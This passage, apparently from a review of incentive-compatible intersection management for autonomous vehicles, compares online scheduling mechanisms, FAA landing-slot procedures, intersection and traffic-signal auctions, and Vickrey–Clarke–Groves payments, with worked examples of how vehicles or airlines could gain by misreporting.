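Sayin and colleagues suggest their mechanism as a guide for handling more than two vehicles. The extension would be difficult even if every vehicle reported truthfully, because the number of possible crossing orders grows from two for two vehicles to more than 3.6 million for ten. Qin and colleagues note that finding the best order can be NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. They also consider two-player games insufficient for intersections where many vehicles and pedestrians compete for the right of way.

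With more vehicles, each would gain less from a lie that leaves the order unchanged. Suppose ten vehicles are packed so closely that each follows the one in front at the minimum gap, and the manager minimises the sum of squared deviations. A vehicle that shifts its report by one second without changing the order then moves the whole queue by only a tenth of a second. But a lie that changes the order can still gain a vehicle 13 seconds for each place it moves up.

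Kearns and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, honest reporting can be nearly optimal when there are many players. Their mediator computes an approximate equilibrium using joint differential privacy, which limits how much one player's report can affect what the mediator suggests to the others. A player's potential gain from deviating shrinks towards zero as the number of players grows.

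For large games in general, this mediator must be able to verify its users' reports. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* drops this requirement for congestion games, where a player's cost depends on how many others choose the same option, as when drivers choose between roads. *Asymptotically Truthful Equilibrium Selection in Large Congestion Games* (2013) also describes a mediator that gets truthful reports in such games without being able to verify them.

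Both results require each player's choice to have at most a small effect on any other player. That is plausible for an app that recommends routes to thousands of drivers across a city. But at a single crossing, a vehicle that goes first can delay the next one by 13 seconds, however many others are waiting behind them.

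## Truthful arrival times in scheduling theory and at airports

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem with shared computers and networks, where users can lie about when they arrive. A static mechanism assumes that all participants are present at the start, as the mechanism for two vehicles does. An online mechanism has to make decisions while participants are still arriving.

### Arrival, departure and value

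*Online Mechanisms* (Parkes, 2007) divides time into periods, with one item to allocate in each. An item that nobody takes is wasted, like an unused crossing slot. Each participant privately knows its arrival period $a_i$, its departure period $d_i$ and the value $w_i$ of getting one item between the two. An item outside that window is worth nothing to the participant.

Participants can lie about their value, and they can report late. But Parkes assumes they cannot report an arrival earlier than the true one, because a participant does not know what it wants, or does not know about the mechanism, until $a_i$. Much of the theory also assumes they cannot report a departure later than the true one.

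A vehicle can save money by reporting its arrival late. Parkes's example of this uses ice cream, but here it is adapted to two crossing slots. Vehicles A and B can use either slot, and vehicle C can use only the second. A slot is worth 100 cents to A, 80 to B and 60 to C. In each period, the manager sells that period's slot to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. If all three vehicles report honestly and on time, A pays 80 cents for the first slot and B pays 60 for the second. If A waits until the second period to report, B gets the first slot for free and A buys the second for 60.

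The remedy is to charge the critical value, the lowest value a vehicle could have reported and still got a slot in its window. For A this is 60, because any higher bid would have won at least the second slot. A now pays 60 even if it reports promptly, so it gains nothing by waiting.

### Why the truth is then the best report

An allocation rule is monotonic if a participant who wins an item would also win with a higher value, an earlier arrival or a later departure. Parkes proves that a deterministic monotonic rule with critical-value payments is strategy-proof if participants cannot report arriving earlier or departing later than they actually do.

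The proof is easy to follow in A's case. If B and C's reports stay the same, the price A has to pay depends only on the window it reports:

| Window A reports | A's price in cents |
|---|---|
| Both periods | 60 |
| First period only | 80 |
| Second period only | 60 |

A's reported value decides whether it wins but does not affect the price. With the full window, A gains 40 cents by reporting 100 or any other value above 60. If a slot were worth only 50 to A, A would have to exaggerate to win and would then lose 10 cents. So A has no reason to lie about its value.

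A also cannot lower the price by reporting a narrower window. If the price for the second period alone were 50, a bid of 55 would win with the narrow window and lose with the wide one, which a monotonic rule does not allow. A cannot claim to arrive earlier or stay longer than it really can, so it can only narrow its window, and no available lie helps it.

Without the limit on late departures, A could also gain by lying. If A had to cross in the first period and said so, it would pay 80. By claiming that it could wait, A would still win the first slot with its bid of 100 but pay only 60.

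Requiring truthfulness lowers the value that an auction can guarantee. Selling each slot to the highest bidder always achieves at least half the value available to a planner who knew the future. Parkes shows that no truthful auction can guarantee more than half if it is deterministic and participation is voluntary, although an algorithm that gets honest reports can guarantee about 62%. If participants can also report departures later than their true ones, such an auction cannot guarantee any fixed fraction. *Online Auctions with Re-usable Goods* cites a similar negative result by Lavi and Nisan for participants who can misreport their times without restriction.

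### Jobs on a shared computer

*Mechanism Design for Online Real-Time Scheduling* (Porter, 2004) allows more kinds of lies. Each user has a job for a shared processor, with a release time, a deadline, a length and a value, and gets nothing if the job finishes after the deadline. The user can submit the job late, pad it with extra work, and claim any value and deadline, but cannot submit it before its release time because the user doesn't know about it until then.

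At each moment $t$, Porter's mechanism runs the available job with the highest priority, which is

$$\hat v_i + \sqrt{k}\,\rho_{\min}\,e_i(t).$$

Here $\hat v_i$ is the declared value, $e_i(t)$ is the time the processor has already spent on the job, $\rho_{\min}$ is the lowest possible value per unit of length, and $k$ is the largest possible ratio between two jobs' values per unit of length. A user whose job is completed pays the critical value and receives the result only at the declared deadline. Users gain nothing by declaring a deadline later than the true one, because the result would arrive too late to be useful.

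Some similar formulas would reward users for submitting late. Suppose that $k$ and $\rho_{\min}$ are both 1, and a running job gets credit for its full length instead of the time already spent on it. Job 1 has a value and length of 10 and can run at any time from 0 to 30. Job 2 has a value and length of 13 and must start at time 6. Job 3 has a value and length of 22 and must start at time 8.

Job 1 starts first, and its priority of 20 prevents job 2 from replacing it at time 6. At time 8, job 3 replaces job 1 and runs until 30, so job 1 misses its deadline. But if the owner of job 1 hides it until time 20, job 2 starts at 6, and its priority of 26 prevents job 3 from replacing it. Job 2 finishes at 19, and job 1 can run from 20 to 30. Under Porter's formula, job 2 would have a priority of only 15 at time 8, so job 3 would replace it and hiding job 1 would not help.

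Porter measures performance by the competitive ratio, the largest factor by which a scheduler that knew all future jobs could do better. The mechanism's ratio is $(1+\sqrt{k})^2+1$, compared with $(1+\sqrt{k})^2$ for the best deterministic algorithm when users are honest. If all jobs have the same value per unit of length, these ratios are 5 and 4. Porter proves that no deterministic mechanism that never pays users can do better.

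In that special case, if users also cannot pad their jobs, a version without payments achieves the same ratio of 5 by using each job's length in place of a reported value. At an intersection, a lorry that takes twice as long to cross as another vehicle would then count as twice as urgent. An intersection manager also can't stop a vehicle halfway across the way a processor can interrupt a job.

### The assumption that fails at an intersection

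In these models, a participant can neither send a report nor use the resource until it arrives. A vehicle, however, can announce a crossing time long before it reaches the intersection, so the manager cannot tell from receiving the message whether the announced time is true.

First-come-first-served by reported passing time is vulnerable because vehicles can report earlier times than they want. Suppose again that A wants to cross at 20 and B at 24, with 13 seconds between entries, but that neither can report an earlier time than it wants. If A reports 20, B crosses at 33 whether it reports 24 or any later time up to 33. If A reports 30, an honest B crosses at exactly 24. Reporting a later time never gets B across closer to 24, and the same reasoning applies to A. The rule would therefore be strategy-proof without payments, since B can gain by lying only if it can report an earlier time, such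 as 19.

Sensors could partly restore the missing assumption by recording when each vehicle reaches the approach or by exposing impossible claims. For example, a vehicle 150 metres away where the speed limit is 15 metres per second cannot legally arrive in less than ten seconds, so the manager could reject a claim that it will arrive in eight.

Neither check reveals that B, which could arrive by 10, would rather cross at 24. The theory would apply only if B were equally happy with any crossing time between its earliest feasible time and some deadline. Even then, B might lie about the deadline, and Porter's solution would be wasteful at an intersection. A computer centre can finish a job early and hold back the result, but an intersection manager could only make the vehicle wait, perhaps while the road was empty.

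### Landing slots in bad weather

Airlines in the United States have faced a similar reporting problem for decades. When bad weather is about to reduce landings at an airport, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts a ground delay programme. It gives incoming flights later landing slots and holds them at their departure airports. An airport that normally lands 60 flights an hour might have slots for only 30.

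The FAA used to allocate arrival slots with a procedure called Grover-Jack, which prioritised flights by how early they could currently operate. Schummer and Vohra (2013), in *Assignment of Arrival Slots*, explain that this relied on private information from the airlines. A flight whose airline reported a mechanical delay could be delayed further, which the industry called the double penalty.

Suppose flights W, X, Y and Z should land at 12:00, 12:10, 12:20 and 12:30, but the weather leaves slots only at 12:00, 12:20, 12:40 and 13:00. A fault means that Y cannot land before 12:35. If its airline doesn't report the fault, Y stays third in line and gets the 12:40 slot, which it can use. If the airline reports it, Y falls behind Z and lands at 13:00, 20 minutes later. Not reporting the fault leaves a falsely early arrival time in place. Parkes's model rules out this kind of lie, but B can tell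 it at the intersection.

The replacement, called ration-by-schedule, orders flights by their original schedule. Y now gets the 12:40 slot whether or not its airline reports the fault. According to *Improving System Performance Through Collaborative Decision Making (CDM)* (Ball, 2001), the reformed programmes were first tried at San Francisco and Newark in January 1998 and extended to all US airports that September.

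A second procedure, Compression, rewards airlines for giving up slots they cannot use. Suppose an airline cancels a flight with a slot at 12:20, and its next flight has a slot at 13:20 but could land at 13:00. Compression moves another airline's flight from 12:40 to 12:20 and gives the first airline the 12:40 slot in return. The first airline cannot use that slot either, so Compression moves a flight from 13:00 to 12:40 and gives the first airline the 13:00 slot. The first airline's next flight then lands 20 minutes earlier.

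### Reporting before and after the change

*Collaborative Decision Making for Air Traffic Management* (Ball, Hoffman and colleagues, 1998) presents a preliminary comparison of the FAA's flight information with and without the data that airlines had begun to send. It compares departure predictions on days with ground delay programmes in February and March 1998, and cancellations from January to May.

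| | San Francisco | Newark |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted departure, with airline data | 27.2 min | 28.2 min |
| Average error in predicted departure, without it | 30.9 min | 35.4 min |
| Average notice of cancellation, with airline data | 44 min before departure time | 47 min before |
| Average notice of cancellation, without it (estimate) | 19 to 49 min after | 29 to 64 min after |

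The airlines' data improved departure predictions for 45% of flights at San Francisco and worsened them for 16%. The reports were therefore informative overall, although some may have been false.

A later study, *Assessing the Benefits of Collaborative Decision Making in Air Traffic Management* (Ball, Hoffman and colleagues, 2000), found that between January 1998 and June 1999 the average prediction error on days with ground delay programmes fell from 28.8 to 26.0 minutes at San Francisco and from 25.5 to 22.3 minutes at Newark.

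It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from better incentives. The errors had started falling before the trials began, and airlines had already been sending data for several months. Before the reform, an airline could report a cancellation only by telephone or by substituting another flight, so even an honest airline had no convenient way to report one. The most direct evidence about incentives is the FAA's acknowledgement, which Schummer and Vohra quote, that airlines withheld information when reporting it would clearly have hurt them under the old procedure.

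Compression also made good use of the information, reducing assigned delay by 12.7% on average in 539 ground delay programmes up to July 1999. Ball and colleagues estimate that airlines could have achieved about half of the total saving by rearranging their own flights.

### Lies that can still pay

Schummer and Vohra prove that an airline cannot gain under Compression by misreporting when its flights could arrive, where a gain means that at least one of its flights lands earlier and none lands later. Reporting too late a time may make a flight miss a slot it could have used, and reporting too early a time may give it a slot it can't use.

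However, an airline can gain by hiding a slot it no longer needs. In one of their examples, airline A has vacant slots at positions 1 and 3, and its remaining flight wants position 4. If A gives up both slots, airline B uses position 1 for one of its flights and trades its own vacant slot, position 2, for position 4. A's flight then lands fifth. If A conceals position 1, B needs position 2 for that flight, so A can trade position 3 for position 4.

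Schummer and Abizada, in *Incentives in Landing Slot Problems* (2017), also consider that an airline may care more about some flights than others and can swap its own flights between its slots. Reporting a falsely early time can then benefit the airline under Compression. In their example, slot 1 is free, and airline A has one flight in slot 2 that cannot arrive any sooner and a more important one in slot 4 that can. If A is honest, another airline's flight takes slot 1, and A ends up with slots 2 and 3. If A claims that its first flight could use slot 1, it gets slots 1 and 3 and can put the important flight in slot 1 and the other in slot 3, so one flight gains and neither loses. The lie leaves no empty slot that would expose it. A company with two cars approaching an intersection could do the same if the manager let it swap their reservations.

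Schummer and Abizada consider rules that leave no usable slot empty, let airlines rearrange their own flights and ignore delay costs when deciding which slots each airline gets. They show that if such a rule also never leaves an airline worse off than under its initial allocation, an airline can sometimes gain by deliberately delaying a flight.

They can, however, remove the reason to hide cancellations. Under their alternative to Compression, each slot has a fixed priority order of airlines. The current owner has the first chance to keep the slot, and if it has no use for it, the slot passes down the list. An airline can exchange a slot it holds for a better one it is offered, and the slot it gives up goes to others. Each airline then arranges its own flights. Under this rule, an airline never gets any flight an earlier slot by postponing a cancellation.

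### Why the airport solution is hard to copy

Ration-by-schedule works because airlines publish their schedules before anyone knows what the weather will be. The order then depends on a public record that an airline cannot change on the day. Buses have timetables, but private cars do not. If an intersection manager let owners register crossing times in advance, they could register early times without penalty, or register trips they did not intend to make. A 1996 US Department of Transportation memo raised a similar concern about airlines creating extra flights to abuse the system.

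The FAA obtained better reports of times partly by no longer using them to set the initial order, but the published schedule contains no information about urgency. As Baek and Balakrishnan (2019) point out, allocation would be more efficient if flights with high delay costs had priority, but the FAA does not know those costs.

Airlines also deal repeatedly with the FAA and with one another. During the reform, they met often, in many cases monthly, to work out the new rules. Kellogg Insight's *Which Plane Lands Last* suggests that an airline that manipulated its slots would probably be caught and punished, so a brief gain would not be worthwhile. Two private cars may never meet again, but their manufacturers have repeated dealings because the same software sends reports at thousands of intersections. A road authority could look for patterns of missed crossing times, though it would find none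 if the software, like B's, always kept to the times it reported.

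## Auctions for the right to cross first

In an auction, vehicles bid money to cross first. Their bids are meant to indicate which passenger would mind waiting most, information that an intersection manager cannot get from reported times or published schedules.

Suppose vehicles A and B arrive together, and whichever goes second has to wait four seconds. A's value of time is one cent per second and B's is five. The total waiting time is four seconds either way, but it costs 20 cents if B waits and four cents if A waits. In *Auction-Based Traffic Management*, Schepperle and Böhm (2008) try to minimise the weighted waiting time, which is each vehicle's waiting time multiplied by its value of time.

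### Paying your own bid or the next one down

In a first-price auction, the winner pays what it bid. Suppose going first is worth 30 cents to car A and 20 cents to car B, and neither sees the other's bid. If both bid their full value, A wins, pays 30 cents and gains nothing. A can do better by shading its bid, which means bidding less than its full value. If it bids 21 cents, it still goes first and gains nine cents.

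A doesn't need to know B's bid to profit from shading. Suppose A knows only that B's bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40 cents. A bid of $b$ then wins with probability $b/40$, so A's average gain is

$$(30 - b)\,\frac{b}{40}.$$

This is largest at $b = 15$, where A gains 5.6 cents on average, compared with nothing if it bids 30.

If every vehicle shades its bid by the same proportion, the crossing order stays the same and only the revenue falls. But vehicles with different expectations shade differently. Suppose A's trip is more urgent, but A bids 15 and B bids 18 because B expects a stronger rival. B then crosses first.

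In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If both vehicles bid truthfully, A pays 20 cents for a slot it values at 30. It would pay the same if it bid 21, and would lose the slot if it bid 15. As with Parkes's critical values, A's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. Bidding truthfully is therefore A's best strategy whatever B does. This holds when there is one slot, one vehicle pays for it, and losing has no effect on later auctions, but intersections rarely meet all three conditions.

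### Selling time slots

*Towards Valuation-Aware Agent-Based Traffic Control* (Schepperle, Böhm and Forster, 2007) describes an exchange in which an intersection manager assigns each vehicle a time slot and the vehicles' software can then trade slots. An express courier could, for example, buy an earlier slot from a driver with time to spare. An auction for the slots followed in the same year. Both designs allowed only one vehicle in the intersection at a time, a limit that Schepperle and Böhm removed in 2008.

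In the 2008 auction, the bidder from each lane is the first vehicle without a slot. The manager announces an interval, and each bidder names a price for the earliest slot it could use in that interval. Vehicles farther back can add money to their lane's bid. The bidder with the highest total gets the slot, and everyone who contributed to that total splits a payment equal to the second-highest total, in proportion to their bids.

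There are two versions. In Free Choice, the interval is a window of about a minute that moves forward with time. In Clocked, the manager divides time into blocks, each as long as the slowest possible crossing, and every slot must fit within one block.

Schepperle and Böhm simulated an intersection with eight incoming lanes and a speed limit of 50 km/h. They compared the auctions with their own version of Dresner and Stone's first-come-first-served system. Free Choice reduced the average weighted waiting time at every traffic level they reported. The table shows the largest reduction for each rule about which vehicles may cross together.

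| Vehicles that may cross together | Traffic level, vehicles per hour | Reduction in weighted waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 480 | 34.5% |
| Those whose paths do not conflict | 1,200 | 38.1% |
| Any, if no two occupy the same conflict area at once | 2,000 | 27.8% |

The unweighted waiting time was at worst slightly higher than under first-come-first-served. Clocked did well in heavier traffic under the two stricter rules. Under the most permissive rule, it was worse than first-come-first-served at every traffic level, because its blocks prevented vehicles from using safe gaps.

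Every simulated vehicle bid its true value of time. In a preliminary test, Schepperle and Böhm randomly lowered bids to between 80% and 100% of the true value, and subsidies to between 50% and 90%, and found no significant effect. The auction can therefore tolerate some random shading, but they did not test whether a vehicle could gain by choosing when to shade.

If the manager held an auction as soon as a vehicle asked for a slot, most auctions would have a single bidder and the system would revert to first-come-first-served. Free Choice brings several vehicles into each auction by moving the end of its window forward in steps of 13.5 seconds. In Clocked, weighted waiting times rose significantly when the manager sold slots more than 54 seconds ahead, the time a vehicle takes to drive the 750 metres from where it can first ask for one. Most auctions then had only one bidder. With no second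 bid and no minimum price, a lone bidder pays nothing, so a vehicle gains by entering an auction before its rivals can.

### Bidding for space and time together

The auction in *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks*, by Vasirani and Ossowski, builds more directly on Dresner and Stone's grid of tiles. A vehicle adds a bid to its reservation request, and the request determines which tiles it needs at which moments. Because a vehicle can't use only part of its path, the auction is combinatorial, which means that participants bid for bundles of items.

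The manager collects bids for one second and then spends another second looking for the set of compatible requests with the highest total bid. If a request with a bid of 100 cents conflicts with three compatible requests, it wins if they bid 30 cents each but loses if they bid 40 cents each. Checking every combination would take too long, so the program repeatedly builds sets of compatible bids, mostly from the highest ones, and keeps the best set it finds. In at least 96% of cases, the total bid of the set found in one second was at least 95% of what the same program found in 100 seconds.

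Each winner pays its own bid, so a vehicle can gain by shading, or bidding less than its slot is worth to it. Shading can change who wins, although Vasirani and Ossowski acknowledge the incentive and argue that it affects only the revenue. If the three compatible vehicles value their slots at 40 cents each but bid 30, and the vehicle in their way values its slot at 100 cents and bids 95, that vehicle wins even though the three slots are worth 120 cents in total. Charging each winner for the cost it imposes on the others would remove the reason to shade, but Vasirani and Ossowski judged that too hard to compute in time.

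The simulations included between 29 and 832 vehicles in half an hour, most of them bidding around 100 cents. High bidders usually had about 30% less delay than low bidders, but bidding more than 1,000 cents brought little further benefit. In light traffic, the average delay was about the same as under first-come-first-served. In heavy traffic it was noticeably longer, and the manager rejected up to four times as many requests, because one high bid could hold up several vehicles that might have crossed together.

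Even a bid of 10,000 cents could not eliminate delay. The manager never takes back a reservation, so a vehicle that wins with 20 cents in one round keeps its tiles even if another offers 200 cents for them two seconds later. Here too, asking early can help more than bidding high. A vehicle that withdraws a bid and submits another must offer at least as much as before. This rule limits manipulation over time, because without it a vehicle could scare rivals away from a slot with a high bid and then buy the slot for less.

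### Waiting for weaker rivals

In Parkes's second-price example with two slots, a vehicle saved money by reporting its arrival late. A vehicle that is already bidding can also save money by losing on purpose. Suppose crossing in the current slot is worth 30 cents to A and crossing in the next one is worth 25. B bids 28 for the current slot. If A bids 30, it wins, pays 28 and gains 2. If A lets B go first and the strongest remaining rival bids 10, A pays 10 for the next slot and gains 15. A's best bid for the current slot is 15 cents, because at that price it gains as much by crossing now as by waiting.

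A needs to know something about the next auction to do this. It may be able to see that the other lanes are nearly empty, and a manufacturer could learn the usual prices at each time of day from thousands of crossings. Rey, Levin and Dixit (2020) report in the introduction to *Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions* that payments based only on the vehicles already present can reward bids below the true value. Their remedy takes later arrivals into account and belongs with the payments for delay caused.

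### Sharing the price within a lane

Carlino, Boyles and Stone's *Auction-based autonomous intersection management* (2013) extended the auctions to stop signs and traffic lights as well as reservations. At a stop sign, the candidates are the vehicles at the front of each lane, but the vehicles behind them may also bid, because they cannot move until the front one does. As in Schepperle and Böhm's design, the bidders in the winning lane together pay the second-highest total, split in proportion to their bids.

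In one example, the front vehicle in a lane bids 30 cents and another behind it bids 20, while the strongest rival lane bids 40. The first lane wins with a combined bid of 50 cents and pays the rival's bid of 40. The two vehicles split this in proportion to their bids, so the front vehicle pays 24 cents and the one behind pays 16.

The front vehicle can do better by bidding less. If it bids 21 cents, the lane still wins, with 41, but the front vehicle now pays $40 \times 21/41$, or about 20.5 cents. It saves 3.5 cents at the expense of the vehicle behind. In general, if the front vehicle bids $b$, the vehicles behind it bid $g$ in total and the second-highest lane bids $s$, the front vehicle pays

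$$s\,\frac{b}{b + g},$$

which rises with $b$. Liao (2021), in *Modular autonomous intersection management simulation for stochastic and priority auction paradigms*, derives this incentive to understate. It also works for the vehicle behind, but if one bids 21 and the other 15, their lane offers only 36 and loses. As in the game of chicken, each does best if only the other gives way, here by bidding in full.

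A front vehicle may not have to pay to cross if the vehicle behind it is very impatient. If the follower bids 45 cents, for example, the front vehicle can bid nothing and let that bid subsidise its crossing. Schepperle and Böhm noted that vehicles might bid low in the hope of such subsidies, and that those behind might respond by offering less.

The follower also risks paying without crossing any sooner, which Liao calls the exposure problem. Suppose A bids 25 cents, B is behind A and bids 10, and C is alone in its lane and bids 30. A's lane wins with 35, and B's share of the price is 8.6 cents. C then outbids B in the next auction, so B crosses third. If B had bid nothing, C would have crossed first and A second, and B would still have been third.

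The "fair wallet", general-purpose bidding software from Carlino and colleagues, never pays for a vehicle ahead. It divides the money left for the trip by the number of intersections still to cross. With 300 cents left, it bids 30 cents per intersection if ten remain and 10 cents if 30 remain. The bid therefore depends on the length of the trip as well as its urgency, so it isn't a direct report of what crossing first is worth at that intersection.

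Rey and colleagues classify this auction as incentive-compatible when all participants are known from the start. The 21-cent example contradicts this even when no vehicles arrive later. The classification is correct only if a single vehicle pays the whole price.

Liao tested misreporting by running each simulation twice, changing only the value of time that one vehicle reported. On average, the vehicle did not benefit from a false report under first-price or second-price payments, though the margins of error were wide. Bidding below one's true value clearly can benefit a bidder in a first-price auction, so the test may have missed this effect because it scaled reports up or down without regard to the rivals' bids. The other vehicles also did not adapt their bids.

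These simulations also show how much capacity an auction can waste. The manager held each auction only after the intersection had emptied, and giving priority to urgent trips is of little use if everyone waits much longer as a result. Even when vehicles from several lanes could win together, the average cost per vehicle, in the simulation's units of value, was 10.1 under first-price payments and 9.3 under second-price payments. It was 0.089 under first-come-first-served, which ignored the value of time.

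### Drivers who bid little or nothing

If higher bidders keep arriving, a low bidder may never get to cross, which computer scientists call starvation. Subsidies from the vehicles behind can help, because every vehicle that joins the lane has a reason to pay for the front one to leave. Schepperle and Böhm cite their 2007 results as evidence that starvation typically isn't serious when subsidies are possible. But a low bidder on an otherwise empty side road has no vehicles behind it to subsidise it. For these cases, they suggest interrupting the auctions once a vehicle has waited a set maximum time, though they did not simulate this. A vehicle close to the limit would then have no reason to bid.

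Vasirani and Ossowski rely on Dresner and Stone's reservation distance, a rule that holds back vehicles in a lane after the manager has refused one closer to the intersection. They argue that a vehicle stopped at the line cannot lose indefinitely, because after a refusal it alone may bid. But as they describe it, the rule only stops bids from vehicles behind it in the same lane, so high bidders in other lanes can apparently keep winning.

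Carlino and colleagues add a "system wallet", a program that multiplies certain bids. It adds one cent to a stuck vehicle's bid and multiplies the total by the number of seconds the vehicle has waited, so a driver who bids nothing counts as bidding 60 cents after a minute. This help does not depend on wealth, so a rich driver who chooses to bid nothing also receives it. The system wallet also favours vehicles heading for emptier roads and those that can cross together with vehicles already approved.

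They tested the auctions on street maps of four cities, with 30,000 drivers setting out over three hours and trip budgets from zero to 500 cents. The table gives average trip times in seconds, weighted by budget. With "equal bids", every driver always bids the same amount. With "fixed bids", each driver bids a constant amount according to priority.

| City | First-come-first-served | Equal bids | Fixed bids | Fair wallet | Fair wallet with system wallet |
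|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 4,853 | 4,812 | 4,666 | 4,428 | 4,240 |
| Baton Rouge | 1,608 | 1,758 | 1,631 | 1,799 | 1,235 |
| Seattle | 4,700 | 2,933 | 2,823 | 2,497 | 3,397 |
| San Francisco | 1,884 | 1,877 | 1,825 | 1,552 | 1,564 |

In Seattle, most of the improvement over first-come-first-served came from counting how many drivers wanted each option and did not depend on differences in bids. Comparing fixed bids with equal bids gives the clearest measure of what different bids achieve, because both use the same bidding software. Fixed bids reduced weighted trip times by 3 to 7%, and the largest reduction, in Baton Rouge, was smaller than the variation between trials.

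The system wallet shortened trips considerably in Baton Rouge but lengthened them in Seattle. Except in Austin, it also made results almost the same under equal bids and the fair wallet. Carlino and colleagues explain that it helped low bidders until they fared nearly as well as high bidders. This protects poorer drivers but removes most of the advantage that higher bidders pay for.

Money is also a flawed measure of urgency because a bid depends partly on wealth. A rich driver going shopping may outbid a poor one on the way to hospital. Carlino and colleagues suggest giving every driver the same allowance of credits instead. The credits would have to belong to the person, not the car, since a rich household could otherwise collect more by buying more cars. Schepperle and Böhm propose returning the revenue to drivers, perhaps in proportion to how long they waited, but they recognise that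 this would change how vehicles bid. A driver in no hurry might bid less to be paid for waiting.

### Auctions that control traffic lights

Recent work also uses auctions to choose signal phases, the groups of movements that get a green light together. *Policy-oriented Multimodal Auction-based Traffic Signal Control through Connected Vehicles* (Roocroft and Rinaldi, 2025) proposes a system in which software bids for every road user within a set distance of the lights. The bid depends on the user's value of time and on how long the user needs to get across, and waiting can double it. The phase with the highest total bid turns green, and its users together pay the second-highest total, split in proportion to their bids.

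One study simulated a real intersection in Bordeaux with about 2,200 vehicles in the peak hour, around a tenth of them bicycles. Letting cyclists bid from 50 metres away instead of five reduced the average delay for all traffic from about 150 seconds per kilometre to just under 100. The average payment rose from about one cent to three. Delays were shorter than with simulated fixed-time signals, but the real lights in Bordeaux also respond to sensors and push buttons.

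A second paper, *Metering traffic flows for perimeter control through auction-based signalling using connected vehicles* by Roocroft and Rinaldi (2025), uses a similar auction to limit traffic into a congested area. When too many vehicles have entered, the manager excludes the movement into the area from bidding until the next five-minute period. On a simulated intersection with 800 vehicles an hour on each approach and a limit of 250 vehicles an hour, the auction let in 365 on average, compared with 608 when the manager converted the limit into fixed green times.

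Both papers assume that the manager knows each user's value of time, and neither tests whether users would report it truthfully. The Bordeaux system measures waiting times itself so that users cannot misstate them, but users declare their own value of time and impatience. The system can also multiply cyclists' bids to give them priority, which Roocroft and Rinaldi concede might weaken the incentive to bid truthfully.

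Sharing the payment weakens the incentive to bid truthfully. Suppose 20 vehicles in one phase bid five cents each, for a total of 100, and bids for the runner-up phase total 60. The winners split the 60 cents in proportion to their bids, so each pays three cents. If one of them bids one cent instead, the phase still wins with 96, and that vehicle pays about 0.6 cents for the same green light. If all 20 do this, their bids total only 20 cents and their phase loses.

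## Charging each vehicle for the delay it causes others

Vehicles that split a price in proportion to their bids can each save money by bidding less. Roocroft and Rinaldi warn that signal auctions which neglect truthful bidding may lose their initial advantage over time. An externality payment removes the link between a vehicle's own bid and its share of the price. It charges each vehicle the cost it imposes on the others, which is their cost of crossing when the vehicle is present minus their cost if it were absent. The simplest case is a second-price auction for a single slot, where the winner pays the runner-up's bid because it keeps the runner-up out of the slot.

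### Why the truth is the best report

Suppose each vehicle $j$ reports a cost $\hat c_j(x)$ for every possible schedule $x$, and the manager picks the schedule $x^*$ with the lowest total reported cost. Vehicle $i$ then pays

$$P_i = \sum_{j \ne i} \hat c_j(x^*) - \min_x \sum_{j \ne i} \hat c_j(x).$$

The second term is the lowest cost the others could have had without vehicle $i$, so nothing that $i$ reports can change it. If $c_i$ is the vehicle's true cost, its cost and payment together come to

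$$c_i(x^*) + \sum_{j \ne i} \hat c_j(x^*) - \text{a constant}.$$

The manager minimises this sum when $i$ reports truthfully, so lying can't lead to a schedule that gives $i$ a lower sum. This holds whether or not the others are honest, so the mechanism is strategy-proof. It is a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, named after the three economists who developed it.

In the example with squared costs, A wants to cross at 20 and B at 24. To keep the numbers simple, the vehicles here enter 12 seconds apart, without the extra one-second step. If both are honest, the manager sends A at 16 and B at 28. Without A, B would have crossed at 24 at no cost, so A pays all of B's cost. The table shows what happens to A if B is honest.

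| A reports | A crosses | B crosses | A's cost from deviating | A's payment | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 15 | 27 | 25 | 9 | 34 |
| 20 | 16 | 28 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| 22 | 17 | 29 | 9 | 25 | 34 |

Reporting 22 benefited A under the 2018 mechanism, which had no payments. With payments, it still gets A one second closer to its preferred time, but A's payment rises by more than A gains. Claiming to be unable to arrive before 17 has the same result as reporting 22. If B lies and reports 22, A's total is 50 if it reports honestly and at least 52 if it also reports 22.

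### What the charge requires

B also pays 16, since A would have crossed on time without B. The two vehicles bear 32 in deviations and 32 in payments, for a total of 64. Under first-come-first-served by reported passing time, honest vehicles would cross at 20 and 32, also for a total of 64. The schedule is better, but the drivers as a group are better off only if they get the money back.

Returning the payments to the drivers can undo the incentive to report truthfully. Suppose the manager gives each vehicle the other's payment. B's payment equals the cost that A appears to suffer, so A receives 16 if it is honest and 25 if it reports 22. Lying therefore lowers A's total cost from $32 - 16 = 16$ to $34 - 25 = 9$. To avoid this, the manager could spend the money on roads or spread it over so many drivers that nobody's report noticeably affects their own refund.

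The manager also has to know each vehicle's cost curve. If every deviation is twice as costly to A as the manager assumes, an honest report of 20 gives A a total of $2 \times 16 + 16 = 48$, while reporting 22 gives it $2 \times 9 + 25 = 43$. A then has a reason to misreport its time because it cannot report its urgency any other way. The false report also improves the schedule, because the vehicles' combined true cost likewise falls from 48 to 43. Letting vehicles report the whole curve, or at least a value of time, would make the false report unnecessary.

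Deviations and payments also need a common unit. The example works if one squared second is worth one cent to both A and B, and if whoever decides what to report cares about both the deviation and the bill. A business traveller whose employer pays the charge, for example, has an incentive to exaggerate.

Computing the payments takes more work than computing the schedule. The manager solves the scheduling problem once with all the vehicles and once without each vehicle, which makes 11 problems for ten vehicles. An approximate solution may not be good enough, because the proof relies on the manager finding the best schedule. If the manager would otherwise choose a poor schedule, a vehicle might gain from a false report that happens to lead the manager to a better one.

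### The 2019 mechanism and the vehicles already present

Sayin, Lin and colleagues, who devised the two-vehicle reporting game, later proposed a mechanism with payments in *Information-Driven Autonomous Intersection Control via Incentive Compatible Mechanisms* (2019). Rey and colleagues describe it as an auction in which every vehicle within range reports its value of time. The manager assigns reservations to all of them, and each vehicle's payment reflects the marginal cost it causes.

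Suriyarachchi, Chandra and colleagues (2022), in *GAMEOPT*, instead describe a vehicle's turn as depending on its distance from the intersection and its number of passengers. The two descriptions are compatible if the number of passengers determines how much a second of delay matters, so that delaying a full minibus counts for more than delaying a car with one person in it. Neither account has vehicles report when they would like to cross.

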